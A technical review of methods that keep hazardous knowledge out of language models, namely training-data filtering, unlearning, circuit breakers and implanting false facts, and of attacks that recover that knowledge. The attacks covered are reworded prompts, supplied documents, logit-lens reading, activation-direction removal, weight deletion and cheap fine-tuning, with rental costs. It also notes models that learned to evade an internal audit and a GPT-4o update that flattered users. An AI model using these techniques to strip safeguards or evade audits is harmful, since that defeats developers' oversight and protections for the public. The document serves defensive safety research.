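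These mixed results are hard to sum up by saying that the model does or doesn't believe something. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, which replicates some of Wang and colleagues' results, argues that measurement is the main problem in this work because language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp beliefs. A developer who uses implantation as a safeguard should therefore test what the model tells someone trying to get the truth out of it, since the safeguard depends on that tendency.

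### Facts that a capable model can check

| Kind of claim | Example from Slocum and colleagues | Did it survive challenges? | Did the stricter probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | Usually | No |
| Event shortly before that date | Dustin Johnson turned down a golf league in 2022 | Usually | In 2 of 5 cases |
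| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually | Mostly |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | Mostly |

Hazardous facts are mostly technical and well established, so false versions of them are most like the Roman concrete example. On this evidence, a model would repeat the false versions and defend them in argument, but its activations for them would probably still differ from those for true knowledge.

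Whether a model can detect a false fact depends largely on whether its other knowledge constrains the answer. A false date for a glaze's invention conflicts with little else, because no general principle determines the year. But a model that knows how the ingredients of Pellock blue melt may be able to work out that a firing temperature of 980 °C is too low, particularly if it can run calculations or search the web. Filtering has the same weakness, since a model may be able to work out a missing fact from related knowledge.

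The developer could prevent this by also falsifying the melting behaviour of the ingredients, but would then mislead people who use the same ingredients in harmless glazes. *What happens when you train models on false facts* found signs of this trade-off. In a model with 3 billion weights, the false claims consistently changed related beliefs but also changed control beliefs that should have stayed the same. A model with 8 billion weights kept its control beliefs more reliably, but the false claims did not always have a strong effect on related beliefs.

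A developer can estimate which false claims a model will adopt from the probability the original model assigns to each false answer. In tests by Slocum and colleagues, this probability predicted about 60% of the variation in success among 24 claims. Larger models, up to 72 billion weights, adopted the claims at least as strongly as smaller ones. But all the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and models that are better at checking their own conclusions may behave differently.

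### How long the false version lasts

Implanted facts can survive a lot of unrelated training. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) added invented paragraphs, each in 200 wordings, to the fine-tuning data of PaLM, a Google model with 8 billion weights, then continued training without them. Paragraphs that contradicted common knowledge left traces for more than 10,000 further training steps, and a partial memory lasted that long after as few as 10 presentations. The model forgot unremarkable or scrambled versions sooner.

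They also found that the weight changes that stored an invented fact were almost at right angles to those from the ordinary fine-tuning, with a cosine of 0.003. This is probably why further training on ordinary text barely disturbed them.

Sun and colleagues' evidence is limited because they used five invented facts, mostly trained on two examples at a time, and measured memory by whether the model could predict a few unusual words in the original passage. A model could pass this test without believing the passage. Claims that contradict common knowledge lasted longest in this experiment, but in Slocum and colleagues' tests they were the easiest to argue a model out of.

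Wang and colleagues found that further fine-tuning on mathematical reasoning did not reduce a model's belief in implanted facts. By contrast, the circuit breakers in O'Brien and colleagues' study failed after fine-tuning on general Wikipedia articles. An implanted fact therefore seems more likely than a circuit breaker to survive a customer's ordinary fine-tuning, although no one has tested the two on the same model.

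Sun and colleagues also tried to remove their invented facts on purpose, with a simple change to training. Every 500 steps, they kept only the largest changes to the weights and undid the rest. Undoing 85% of the changes nearly erased the invented facts, while the model still learned its main task. This protects a developer against false data slipped into the training set, but it is little evidence that an attacker could remove false facts from a finished model. The method needs the weights from before the false data arrived, and an attacker who had those could simply use the earlier model.

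In *Targeted Insertion, Untargeted Reversal*, Le-Cascarino studies reversal after SDF more directly, by implanting claims and then training the model away from them. This is a course project with 34 eligible questions, too few to estimate reliably how hard relearning is.

A sound test would apply Deeb and Roger's split to implanted facts. It would fine-tune the model on the true versions of some of those facts, then score its answers about the rest as true, implanted or neither. Wang and colleagues propose a similar standard, in which a model could not tell its true beliefs from its implanted ones even after fine-tuning meant to teach it the difference.

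None of the SDF studies described here runs such a test to that standard, so there is no reliable figure to compare with the amount of retraining needed to recover knowledge after filtering or RMU. Two results suggest that SDF would do badly. Deeb and Roger's attack recovered most of the true answers from models trained on wrong ones. Slocum and colleagues' stricter probe, trained on some subjects, could also detect false implants in others, and fine-tuning might train the whole model to do the same. Neither result is conclusive, because wrong-answer training is much cruder than SDF and a probe only reads the model's activations. Still, a developer releasing open weights has no grounds to assume that SDF has removed the true facts.

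### Damage to other knowledge

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, compared methods that teach false answers with others that suppress the true ones or train the model to refuse. They made two chat models with 7 and 8 billion weights forget facts about 200 famous people. Their retain cost is

$$C_r = \frac{\Delta_r}{\Delta_f}$$

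where $\Delta_f$ is the fall in accuracy on the forget set and $\Delta_r$ the fall on the retain set. A cost of 1 means that the model loses a point of unrelated knowledge for every point of target knowledge. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B. Its last column is the score on HaluEval, a test involving false statements on general subjects, where higher is better.

| Method | Forget-set accuracy | Retain-set accuracy | Retain cost | HaluEval |
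|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 92.1% | – | 70.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 46.8% | 79.3% | 0.28 | 65.7% |
| Training to refuse | 51.7% | 74.1% | 0.44 | 85.1% |
| False passages | 62.4% | 53.2% | 1.30 | 38.2% |
| Alternative answers | 28.1% | 52.8% | 0.61 | 45.4% |

Training on false passages removed the least target knowledge and caused more than four times as much collateral damage as gradient ascent for the same amount of forgetting. On the other model, Mistral 7B, collateral damage by the same measure was 1.60, against 0.45 for gradient ascent.

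Contradictions among the passages explain part of this. One passage might say that the novelist Stephen King was born in Beijing and another that he was born in Tokyo. Ye and colleagues compared the weight changes that different passages would cause, and found that nearly half the pairs of false passages would move the weights in opposing directions, compared with fewer than 10% of pairs of true passages.

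They then gave each person one consistent false biography, generated 500 passages from it, and discarded any that contradicted it. This removed almost all the opposing pairs. In this experiment, which used its own training settings, forget-set accuracy was 48.8% with the contradictory passages and 37.6% with the consistent ones, while retain-set accuracy barely changed, from 57.2% to 56.6%. Measured against the original model's scores in the table, the retain cost fell from about 0.80 to 0.65. That is still more than twice the retain cost of gradient ascent, so contradictions can't be the whole problem.

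The HaluEval results suggest that training a model to state falsehoods on one subject makes it less truthful on others. But HaluEval may be an imperfect measure of truthfulness, because training the model to refuse raised its score well above the original model's, and Ye and colleagues suspect that the test rewards refusals. They give no HaluEval score for the consistent biographies, so it's unclear whether removing contradictions would reduce the loss of truthfulness.

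Sun and colleagues found a more specific spillover. After learning the invented fact that mammals appeared 79 million years ago, their model also gave 79 as the running speed of mammals and the distance they travelled.

Wang and colleagues found much less damage from SDF. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B changed little on tests of general knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. GPT-4o-mini lost a good deal of ability, which the team attributes to having to present each document as the assistant's reply in OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The larger models and the shared universe context may explain why SDF did less damage than Ye and colleagues' false passages, but the two teams used different tests. Anyone claiming that implantation is harmless should report accuracy on neighbouring subjects and the rate of false statements on unrelated ones.

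### Honest users and the model's trust

Even perfectly targeted falsehoods would mislead people with good reasons to ask. A potter who fires Pellock blue at 980 °C wastes a batch, but a doctor treating a poisoning could seriously harm a patient by relying on a false account of the poison. The model gives its false answer as fluently as a true one, so the user has no warning.

Another objection concerns the relationship between the developer and the model. Wang and colleagues note that current models often express discomfort about learning false information, and that philosophers disagree about whether such preferences deserve moral weight. Models that come to expect developers to alter their beliefs may also stop trusting what humans tell them, even when a developer urgently needs them to believe something true. A critic could add that fine-tuning data ought to be more reliable than web text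 because the developer chooses it.

Wang and colleagues advise caution about using SDF outside research. If a developer does use it in a widely deployed model, they recommend disclosing this to the public and to the model, though not necessarily telling the model which facts are false. Sam Marks, one of the team, has defended disclosure by comparing the developer to a virology lecturer who says on the first day that some of the course material is false, in order to hinder anyone planning to misuse it. He thinks students would still trust the lecturer on other matters.

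Telling a model that it is being taught falsehoods seems to do little to weaken the implanted beliefs. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of Wang and colleagues' account of SDF before implanting false claims, and it adopted the claims as strongly as it did without that training. Even when every document carried a notice that it was synthetic and meant to instil a falsehood, only the claims that contradicted basic knowledge were weakened. The implants failed completely when the team trained the model on chats that told it to pretend the claims were true, apparently because it learned to play a role rather than to believe them.

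The same results show how little a general disclosure helps users. If the developer discloses only that some of the model's beliefs are false, the model can't identify which ones and can only warn people about everything. If the developer names the subject, the model can tell the potter not to rely on its glaze temperatures. This also alerts an attacker, who still lacks the true figure but now knows not to act on the false one. None of these experiments measured whether disclosure preserves a model's trust. It might instead teach the model that its developer's training data is generally unreliable.

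Withholding information causes less of both problems. A developer who filters out the firing temperature tells the model nothing false, so the model has less reason for distrust. Honest users still lose a useful answer, and a filtered model may invent one. But its guesses are likely to vary between attempts, which gives users a chance to notice, whereas SDF is designed to make the false answer consistent and surround it with supporting detail. Developers can also train a filtered model to decline such questions, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine. Implantation's extra problems would be justified only if it protected the knowledge better than withholding does, and the missing relearning test is the most likely to show whether it can.

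## Recovery without retraining: prompts, supplied documents and internal probes

An attacker who can't fine-tune a model can still reword questions, put documents in the prompt or, with a copy of the weights, read and alter the activations. Most of these attacks supply few or none of the answers, so when one succeeds, the knowledge was probably already in the model's weights. But a document that contains the answer can work even on a model that never learned the fact.

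### Rewording the question

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on WMDP-Bio, using versions of three open-weight model families. They changed only the question, by translating it, turning it into a conversation or a poem, replacing its technical terms, or putting solved examples or irrelevant text in front of it.

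The unprotected Zephyr-7B model scored 66.5%. Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) cut this to about 30%, but a passage of irrelevant text in another language raised it to 57.3%, restoring about three quarters of the lost accuracy. The passage contained no biology, so the answers must have come from the weights. The researchers could not explain why this prompt worked so much better than the others, but suggested that its unusual tokens may disrupt the suppression that ELM trains into the model.

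Models treated with RMU or circuit breaking resisted all the prompts and kept their general ability. Models treated with TAR, RepNoise or either of two other methods also resisted the prompts, but they scored lower on a short version of MMLU, so general damage may explain part of their resistance.

The RMU model may have kept more knowledge than its overall score of about 30% suggests. It gave a valid answer letter only 40% of the time, but when it did, it was right about 40% of the time, well above chance. However, it may simply have managed the right format on the easier questions.

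Chen and colleagues tested a wider range of prompts on harmless facts about public figures, fictitious authors and Harry Potter. Of their methods, training on invented answers is the closest to false-fact implantation. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B after unlearning facts about 30 public figures. A reply scores 1 if it contains all the words of the true answer in order. The original model scored 0.794.

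| Unlearning method | Plain question | Best reworded prompt | Best string found by search | Best of 50 random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | 0.456 | 0.805 | 0.664 | 0.922 |
| Invented answers | 0.588 | 0.673 | 0.501 | 0.872 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.274 | 0.157 | 0.437 | 0.566 |
| NPO | 0.869 | 0.861 | 0.792 | 0.953 |

Telling the refusal-trained model to play an obedient assistant restored its original score. The model trained on invented answers revealed much less. Chen and colleagues suggest that a coherent alternative answer is harder to bypass than a refusal, which indicates that the model is withholding information.

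Invented answers do worse in the last column. When the team sampled 50 answers to each question with high randomness, the best one was usually close to the truth. This overstates what an attacker would gain, since they would not know which of the 50 was right, but it shows that the model could still produce answers close to the true one.

The model unlearned with NPO (negative preference optimisation), which trains a model to disfavour the true answers, scored above the original model before any attack, as did all 12 unlearned versions of a smaller model, Phi-3. These models had lost nothing for an attack to recover, so reporting only that the attacks failed to raise their scores would make the unlearning methods look robust.

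Some unlearned knowledge also came back when the question was reversed. One model denied that there was any such character when asked who was headmaster of Hogwarts, but when asked who Albus Dumbledore was, it replied that he was the headmaster. A tester should therefore ask both for Pellock blue's firing temperature and for glazes that need 1,140 °C.

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) also finds that unlearned models can do well on TOFU's plain questions but still leak unlearned information under adversarial prompts. Translation recovered some answers too, particularly in German and Spanish, but adversarial prompts had a larger effect. The study used a language model to judge leaks, and a manual check of ten replies agreed with the judge on only seven, so the exact leak rates are uncertain.

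*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) includes an attack that consists of storing a model's weights at lower precision. Many people do this to save memory, so someone could carry out the attack by accident. If unlearning moved the weights by less than the rounding step, the unlearned model can round to the same weights as the original.

Translation is less effective against implanted facts. Slocum and colleagues trained models on false documents in English, then asked about the claims in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. The models gave the false version as often as in English. Together with the jailbreak test of SDF, this suggests that rewording a question is rarely enough to make a model give the true version.

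However, questioning a model can reveal which facts are false. When Slocum and colleagues asked models whether they had any surprising beliefs, the models often named the implanted one. This is probably another effect of the surprised wording in the synthetic documents. Models trained only on those documents could sometimes also identify the subject when told that they had learned something false, but the team normally added web pages and a fixed marker to the training data, which almost eliminated this second weakness.

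### Supplying the missing knowledge

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that removing knowledge from a model isn't enough to stop the model from using it.

1. The developer's real aim is to stop the model from doing something, such as helping to build a weapon. Removing knowledge is only a means to that end.
2. A capable model can use information in its prompt to do tasks it never met in training. This is called in-context learning.
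3. Forbidden knowledge is made of simpler pieces, many of which the model needs for permitted work.
4. A user can therefore describe the missing idea in terms of the pieces that remain, and the model can work out the rest.
5. Unlearning can't remove text more thoroughly than never training on it would, and a model that never trained on it can learn the idea from the prompt in the same way.

They conclude that developers also need to filter what users send to a model and what it sends back.

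Their example is a model that has learned the concepts of ears, eyes, tails, size, stripes and galloping. It represents a cat by its ears, eyes and tail, a tiger as a big striped cat, and a zebra as a big striped animal that gallops. The developer can remove the concept of a tiger, but also removing stripes would damage the concept of a zebra. A user can then restore the tiger concept by explaining to the model that a tiger is a big striped cat.

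The fifth step extends the argument from unlearning to filtering. Shumailov and colleagues express the result as

$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X})$$

where $M$ is the original model, $\hat{M}$ the model without the forbidden knowledge, and $\hat{X}$ the material that the developer wanted to remove. With the right prompt, the second model should respond to this material much as the first one does.

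The paper reports no experiments. The open-book test by O'Brien and colleagues supports the claim only in the simplest case, where the model has to find one fact in one short text.

The fourth step is the most doubtful, because it depends on how much the user has to know. Almost anyone can describe a tiger in a few words, but no general description of glazes will supply the figure of 1,140 °C, so the user may have to provide it. The argument is therefore stronger for ideas that follow from common knowledge than for facts that nobody could work out. The equation also sets no limit on the length of the prompt. A sentence may be enough to restore one fact, but restoring a specialist's knowledge of a field could take many books' worth of text.

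A successful prompt may also draw out knowledge the model gained from text that the filter missed. Rathi and Radford describe an early language model whose training data seemed to contain no French. It still showed a basic command of French when prompted in context, probably because other documents contained stray French. To show that a model learned a subject from the prompt, researchers need to rule out that it learned the subject from leftover text in its training data.

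### What a model adds to a document

An obvious objection to Shumailov and colleagues is that someone who already has the dangerous document gains little from a model that can read it. This objection is sound when the model only looks up a fact. For example, a potter whose manual gives the firing temperature of Pellock blue can find it without help.

The reply is weaker if the potter can't follow the manual. A model could explain the manual's terms, convert its measurements or reconcile it with another manual that describes the process differently. Removing texts about the glaze from the training data might not prevent this, because the chemistry and arithmetic needed appear in many other texts.

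Troubleshooting is harder to judge. Suppose the potter follows the manual and the glaze comes out grey. The manual may not mention the cause, even if experienced potters discuss it elsewhere. If the filter removed those discussions, the model has less to draw on, even with the manual in the prompt. If the cause is a general fault in the kiln, the model may still find it. Filtering and unlearning could therefore reduce the help a model gives to someone who has the main document, but the size of the reduction probably depends on the problem.

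If the model also has a search tool, the user no longer needs to have the document. The model can look for sources, choose between them and combine them. The reply depends on the user having already done this work, which may be the hardest part.

The open-book test doesn't settle any of these cases. A better test would give filtered and unfiltered models the same incomplete set of harmless technical papers, then measure how well each diagnosed a failed procedure. If the two did equally well, filtering would offer little protection against a user who supplies documents. None of the experiments described here made that comparison, on either hazardous or proxy knowledge.

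Filters on input and output, which Shumailov and colleagues recommend, also have weaknesses. A request may be harmful only in a context that the filter can't see, and a user can split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. A refusal can help an attacker by showing which of several recipes is worth pursuing. Anyone who runs an open-weight model themselves can leave the filters out.

### When a true source contradicts an implanted fact

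A supplied document can contradict the facts implanted in a model, whereas a filtered model has no competing facts. If a model learned that Pellock blue fires at 980 °C and the user supplies a manual that gives 1,140 °C, it could follow the manual, stick with the figure it learned or report that the two disagree.

The effect of putting a true description in the system prompt seems to depend on how the question is asked. It changed the answers of Wang and colleagues' models much more on multiple-choice tests than on open questions. An attacker can choose whichever form works better, and could ask what temperature the manual gives instead of what temperature is correct.

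A model can use a document without believing it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* reports the reverse experiment on an unmodified model, Qwen3-8B, with the false fact in the prompt and the true one in the weights. When the model went along with the false fact, it almost always named the prompt as its source. Its activations also showed signs that it had registered the fact as false. If an SDF model treats a true manual in the same way, it may attribute the figure of 1,140 °C to the manual and still use it in every calculation, which would be enough for the attacker.

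Other results suggest more resistance. The same study trained 25 models with SDF, each on one false fact. After each model answered a question, the user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed. These models kept to the false fact more often than models that had received it only in the prompt, both under this challenge and when a question took the true version for granted. But the user only claimed that sources disagreed, which is weaker evidence than the sources themselves.

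Slocum and colleagues repeated Wang and colleagues' side-by-side comparison of the true and false accounts, which came closer to supplying the model with a source. Larger models chose the implanted false account more often than smaller ones did, and longer reasoning again had little effect. An attacker therefore can't count on a more capable model to reject the false account, at least among models of that generation.

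A model that reports a conflict between a true fact and the implanted false one may reveal the true fact. The reasoning of one of Slocum and colleagues' models included the common advice to bake cakes at 350 °F, but the model still settled on the implanted 450 °F. A user who could read that reasoning would see both figures. If the true fact were hazardous, the model would have disclosed it while recommending against it.

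Implanting false facts might hinder attackers most when they need help troubleshooting. For example, a potter whose glaze comes out grey might lower a correct kiln temperature because the model answered that the kiln was too hot. Or the potter might notice that the answer contradicts the manual and realise that the model is unreliable. These experiments measured only the models' answers, so they can't show which outcome is more likely.

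They also used subjects such as baking, gravity and recent events. Wang and colleagues tested hazardous topics, but with jailbreaks rather than true documents. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that an SDF belief may be a kind of role-play or may appear only in some contexts. Results about cakes may therefore not carry over to weapons. Developers have no direct evidence that implanted facts about hazardous topics withstand supplied documents.

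### Reading the answer before the model suppresses it

An attacker or auditor who has the model's weights can look for knowledge that never appears in its output. One tool for this is the logit lens. A language model processes text in layers, and a final step turns the last layer's activations into scores for possible next tokens. The logit lens applies this step to an earlier layer's activations, which gives a rough view of the answer the model would give if it stopped there.

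Suppose an unlearned model answers a question about Pellock blue with nonsense, but its middle layers strongly favour 1,140 °C. The prompt didn't contain the figure, so the earlier layers must have retrieved it or worked it out from information in the weights. The later layers then kept it out of the answer. This is good evidence of suppression, and someone who can read the middle layers can get the figure without the output.

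Evidence from a probe is less clear, because the probe can learn a test's answers or shortcuts from its own training data. Running the same procedure on a model that never learned the subject shows how much of the probe's success comes from that training data.

Finding nothing in the middle layers is weaker evidence that the knowledge has gone, because a method may stop the model from starting the retrieval. The fact then stays in the weights but never appears in the activations. Jang and colleagues found this with ELM. Without changing the weights, they recovered much more knowledge with their probes once they added the irrelevant text to the question.

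### Undoing unlearning from the inside

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) showed early on, in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, that unlearning hides knowledge much as refusal training does. They applied similar attacks to three versions of Zephyr-7B, one unlearned with RMU, one with NPO, and one trained to refuse questions about the same hazardous subjects. They counted the answer letter with the highest probability as the model's choice, so that refusals and gibberish wouldn't hide what it knew. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio.

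| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading earlier layers with the logit lens | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Adding a prefix found by computer search | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deleting a small set of weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Removing one direction from each layer's activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

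The logit lens found almost nothing in the RMU model, but removing one direction from the activations at each layer restored the model's full score. On the forbidden subject, RMU produces meaningless activations, noise that probably disrupts the processing that would retrieve the answer. That would explain the logit lens result. The weights still hold the answer, so the model can retrieve it once the attack removes the noise.

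Deleting a small set of weights raised every model's score by more than 10 points. The set made up 0.9% of the weights in the RMU model and at most 2.4% in the others. Deletion can't teach a model any biology, so those weights must have been helping to block knowledge stored elsewhere.

The last row does involve training, but only on harmless text. Training on ten retain-set examples raised the RMU model's score by 31.7 points, or about 400 of the 1,273 questions, far more answers than the model could plausibly have learned from those examples. With 1,000 examples, all three models recovered completely.

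The search for a prefix used only six of the test questions, so the prefix is unlikely to have contained many answers. Earlier researchers had reported that such searches failed against RMU. Łucki and colleagues succeeded by adapting the search to RMU's noise, which had been obstructing it. The noise probably also explains why RMU did so well against Jang and colleagues' fixed list of prompts, which were not designed to get around it.

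Getting an unlearned model to choose the right multiple-choice answer is easier than getting it to give useful help. With some prefixes, the RMU model could hold a conversation about the hazardous subject again, but its replies were often wrong and overconfident. The prefixes that produced the highest multiple-choice scores did not always restore coherent text.

The evidence against NPO is less complete. Removing a direction from the NPO model's activations restored less than half of its lost accuracy, and Łucki and colleagues see signs that NPO removes knowledge more deeply. But ten harmless examples restored two thirds of the model's lost accuracy on WMDP-Bio, so most of the knowledge had remained. NPO also did more damage than RMU, lowering the MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%.

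Most of these attacks need the model's full weights, and the original proposal for RMU did not claim to protect against attackers who have them. The basic version of the direction attack also needs the model from before unlearning, which an attacker could question directly instead, but Łucki and colleagues developed a version that works without it. They did not test a filtered model, so their results don't measure how much the same attacks would raise the score of a model that had never learned the material.

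### How far an internal audit can be trusted

*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a definition that captures why success and failure count differently. Let $f^u$ be the unlearned model, $f^r$ the model after an auditor's attack, and $L$ the loss on the forget set $D_f$. If

$$L(f^u, D_f) \ge \alpha \quad \text{and} \quad L(f^r, D_f) \le \beta$$

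then the difference $\Delta = \alpha - \beta$ measures how much the attack recovered. The definition asks only that some attack achieve this, so one success is enough to show a weakness. If every attack fails, a better one may still exist. The study also points out that methods which act only through the prompt or the choice of output tokens fail at once, since they leave the original weights in place.

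*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) argues that developers should let auditors inspect a model's internals, just as a security reviewer might be allowed to read a program's source code. In its experiments, models passed tests of their outputs even though their activations still carried information about the forgotten data.

*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) supports this on a larger scale, with 398 public models and eight unlearning methods. It scores each model on how accessible the target knowledge remains inside it. Most of the models, including many that had passed the usual tests of forgetting, scored well above a model trained only on the retained data. Fine-tuning attacks tended to recover more knowledge from models that had scored higher beforehand.

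The score stopped being reliable once it became a training target. When the researchers trained models to lower it, the score fell because the models learned to evade the audit, and later attacks recovered more knowledge. A developer who quotes a good result on an internal audit should therefore say whether anyone used that audit, or a similar one, to train or select the model.

An audit of a model's activations can reveal the subject of an implanted fact, even if it can't recover the truth. Slocum and colleagues compared the activations of SDF models with those of the original model on ordinary web pages unrelated to the implanted claims. The average difference decoded to words about the implanted subject. When they added more of this difference to the activations, the model began to write text that resembled the synthetic documents. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation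 Differences* (2025) studies the same effect in several SDF models and finds that using fewer synthetic documents, or mixing in unrelated text, weakens the traces.

The comparison requires the original model, so it is more useful to an auditor than to an attacker. An auditor could use it to check whether a developer had implanted facts on undisclosed subjects.

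## Choosing and combining methods for a particular release

The best method for a release depends on what users can do with the model and whether pretraining has finished. Circuit breaking fails after a little fine-tuning, but this matters less if nobody outside the company can fine-tune the model. Filtering the training data doesn't help a developer whose model has already trained on the dangerous text.

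### A closed model reached only by prompts

An attacker who can only send prompts can reword questions, try jailbreaks and paste in documents, but can't train the model or alter its activations. This rules out the attacks that most easily undid RMU and circuit breaking. Both methods withstood the reworded prompts that Jang and colleagues tried, and the computer search that got past RMU used the model's weights. Circuit breaking is probably the better choice, because it also stopped models from answering questions about a biology abstract in the prompt. A developer can add it to a finished model and keep using monitoring and input filters.

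O'Brien and colleagues see two reasons to filter the training data even here. Classifiers that screen prompts will probably let some attacks through, and a model that never learned the answer then has less to reveal. Filtering could also support a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. If the developer attacked its own model by fine-tuning it and changing its activations, and the knowledge did not come back, that would be evidence that the model lacks it. An unlearned model would probably fail such a test, even if no customer could run the attack.

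The developer has little reason to use false facts in this case, because it has other ways to withhold an answer and the falsehoods would mislead honest users.

A developer can also correct mistakes in a closed model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version.

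A user can still supply documents on a subject that the circuit breaker doesn't cover, or split a dangerous task into questions that each look harmless. Someone who steals the weights can attack the model in all the ways they could attack an open-weight one.

### A closed model with a fine-tuning service and search

A fine-tuning service lets customers change the model's weights, but only with examples the developer accepts. Screening those examples would not protect circuit breaking, because even fine-tuning on general Wikipedia text can disable it.

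An attacker trying to restore biology knowledge to a filtered model has to upload biology text, which a classifier can look for. Screening customers' data therefore protects a filtered model much better than an unlearned one. Screening alone is not enough, because attackers can disguise harmful training data. Casper and colleagues list reliable detection of such disguises as an open problem and note that several published attacks worked through fine-tuning services.

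A developer without a filtered model can apply unlearning again after each customer's fine-tuning, as Li and colleagues suggest. This requires an extra training run for every customer, and a test that the model can still do what the customer trained it to do.

Search can supply the documents that filtering kept out, and circuit breaking helps only while it remains intact. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, no safeguard resisted fine-tuning combined with a supplied document, so the simplest precaution is not to offer fine-tuning and search together. A developer could turn off search for customers' fine-tuned models or block hazardous sources in the search tool. Customers could still paste a paper into the prompt, and the developer would have to rely on monitoring to catch this.

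No one knows how much dangerous ability web search would restore to a filtered model. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search the web for answers in their field better than laypeople do. A model that knows little biology may also search for it badly, but they know of no direct test of this in large models.

### An open-weight release

Once the weights are public, an attacker can fine-tune the model, alter its activations, supply documents and combine all of these. Filtering is the only one of the three methods with good evidence that it slows such an attacker. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) ranks it among the most durable defences available. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, produced the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. By contrast, Casper and colleagues estimate that the best safeguards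 added after pretraining survive only several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning by independent researchers.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model is still worthwhile, since the two together resisted more kinds of attack than either did alone. It mainly helps against people who don't modify the weights. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups of potential misusers: ordinary users who rely on published jailbreaks, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the developer's. Circuit breaking may protect against ordinary users only until a professional team strips out the safeguards and publishes a copy for them to download. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

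The developer should not rely on false facts here, because nobody has properly tested whether fine-tuning brings the true ones back. An attacker can also still supply the model with documents or fine-tune it on good data, whichever methods the developer uses.

The developer must therefore also decide whether to release the weights at all. Tse and colleagues recommend full release if the risk is broadly acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning, restricted or staged release if the risk is tolerable only with further precautions, and no release if the model crosses a red line, such as one for biological threats. The developer should base this judgement on what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model by fine-tuning it, rather than on how the model behaves as released.

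Caution makes sense because a developer can open a closed model later but can't recall an open one. When Casper and colleagues wrote, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b was being downloaded over 3 million times a month from one site. Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then more users got access, including through an interface. Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This account comes from the framework, which Z.AI helped to write, so the developer is describing its own release. A staged release gives the developer time to run relearning attacks before anyone else can, but that time helps only if the developer is willing to withhold the weights when the results are bad.

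### What an attack costs

The 10,000-step fine-tuning attack by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 data-centre processors, or about 34 processor-hours. Amazon's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists reserved H200s at $5.97 to $6.865 per processor-hour, with a price update due in October 2026. *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* (2026), from the smaller vendor Jarvislabs, lists its own price as $4.59, or $2.29 for spare ("spot") capacity that a vendor can usually take back at short notice. It puts on-demand prices at the largest cloud companies at $10.00 to $10.60.

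| How the attacker rents | Price per processor-hour | Price of 34 processor-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Jarvislabs, spot | $2.29 | $78 |
| Jarvislabs, standard | $4.59 | $156 |
| AWS, reserved | $5.97 to $6.865 | $203 to $233 |
| Largest cloud companies, on demand | $10.00 to $10.60 | $340 to $360 |

AWS rents H200s only in groups of eight, so an attacker who used two for 17 hours and left six idle would pay $812 to $934. An attacker would probably also make several attempts with different settings.

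Rental prices for H200s have risen 160% since January 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, which cites figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. If the Jarvislabs price followed the market, the $156 attack would have cost about $60 in January. That fits the estimate by Casper and colleagues that attacks of thousands of steps may cost tens of dollars.

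The model in this attack was small. If the cost rises in proportion to size, the same attack on a model with 690 billion weights would cost a hundred times as much, about $16,000 to $23,000 at standard Jarvislabs and AWS prices. Tse and colleagues expect the compute and skill needed to attack the largest models to limit this kind of misuse mainly to well-resourced actors.

An attacker may spend more on good data than on processors. The WMDP datasets and evaluations reportedly cost over $200,000 to make, roughly a thousand times the price of renting processors for the attack. The comparison is loose, because that sum covers three subjects and includes writing exam questions, which an attacker wouldn't need. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting high-quality fine-tuning data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take significant expert input. Hazardous data may be harder to assemble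 than a harmless proxy, because the attacker needs someone who can recognise which texts matter. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, models learned more from papers chosen by experts than from text picked by a classifier.

Data is much less of an obstacle for an attacker if the developer relied on unlearning. Łucki and colleagues restored most of an RMU model's lost accuracy with ten harmless examples, so an attacker would need no hazardous text and almost no computing time.

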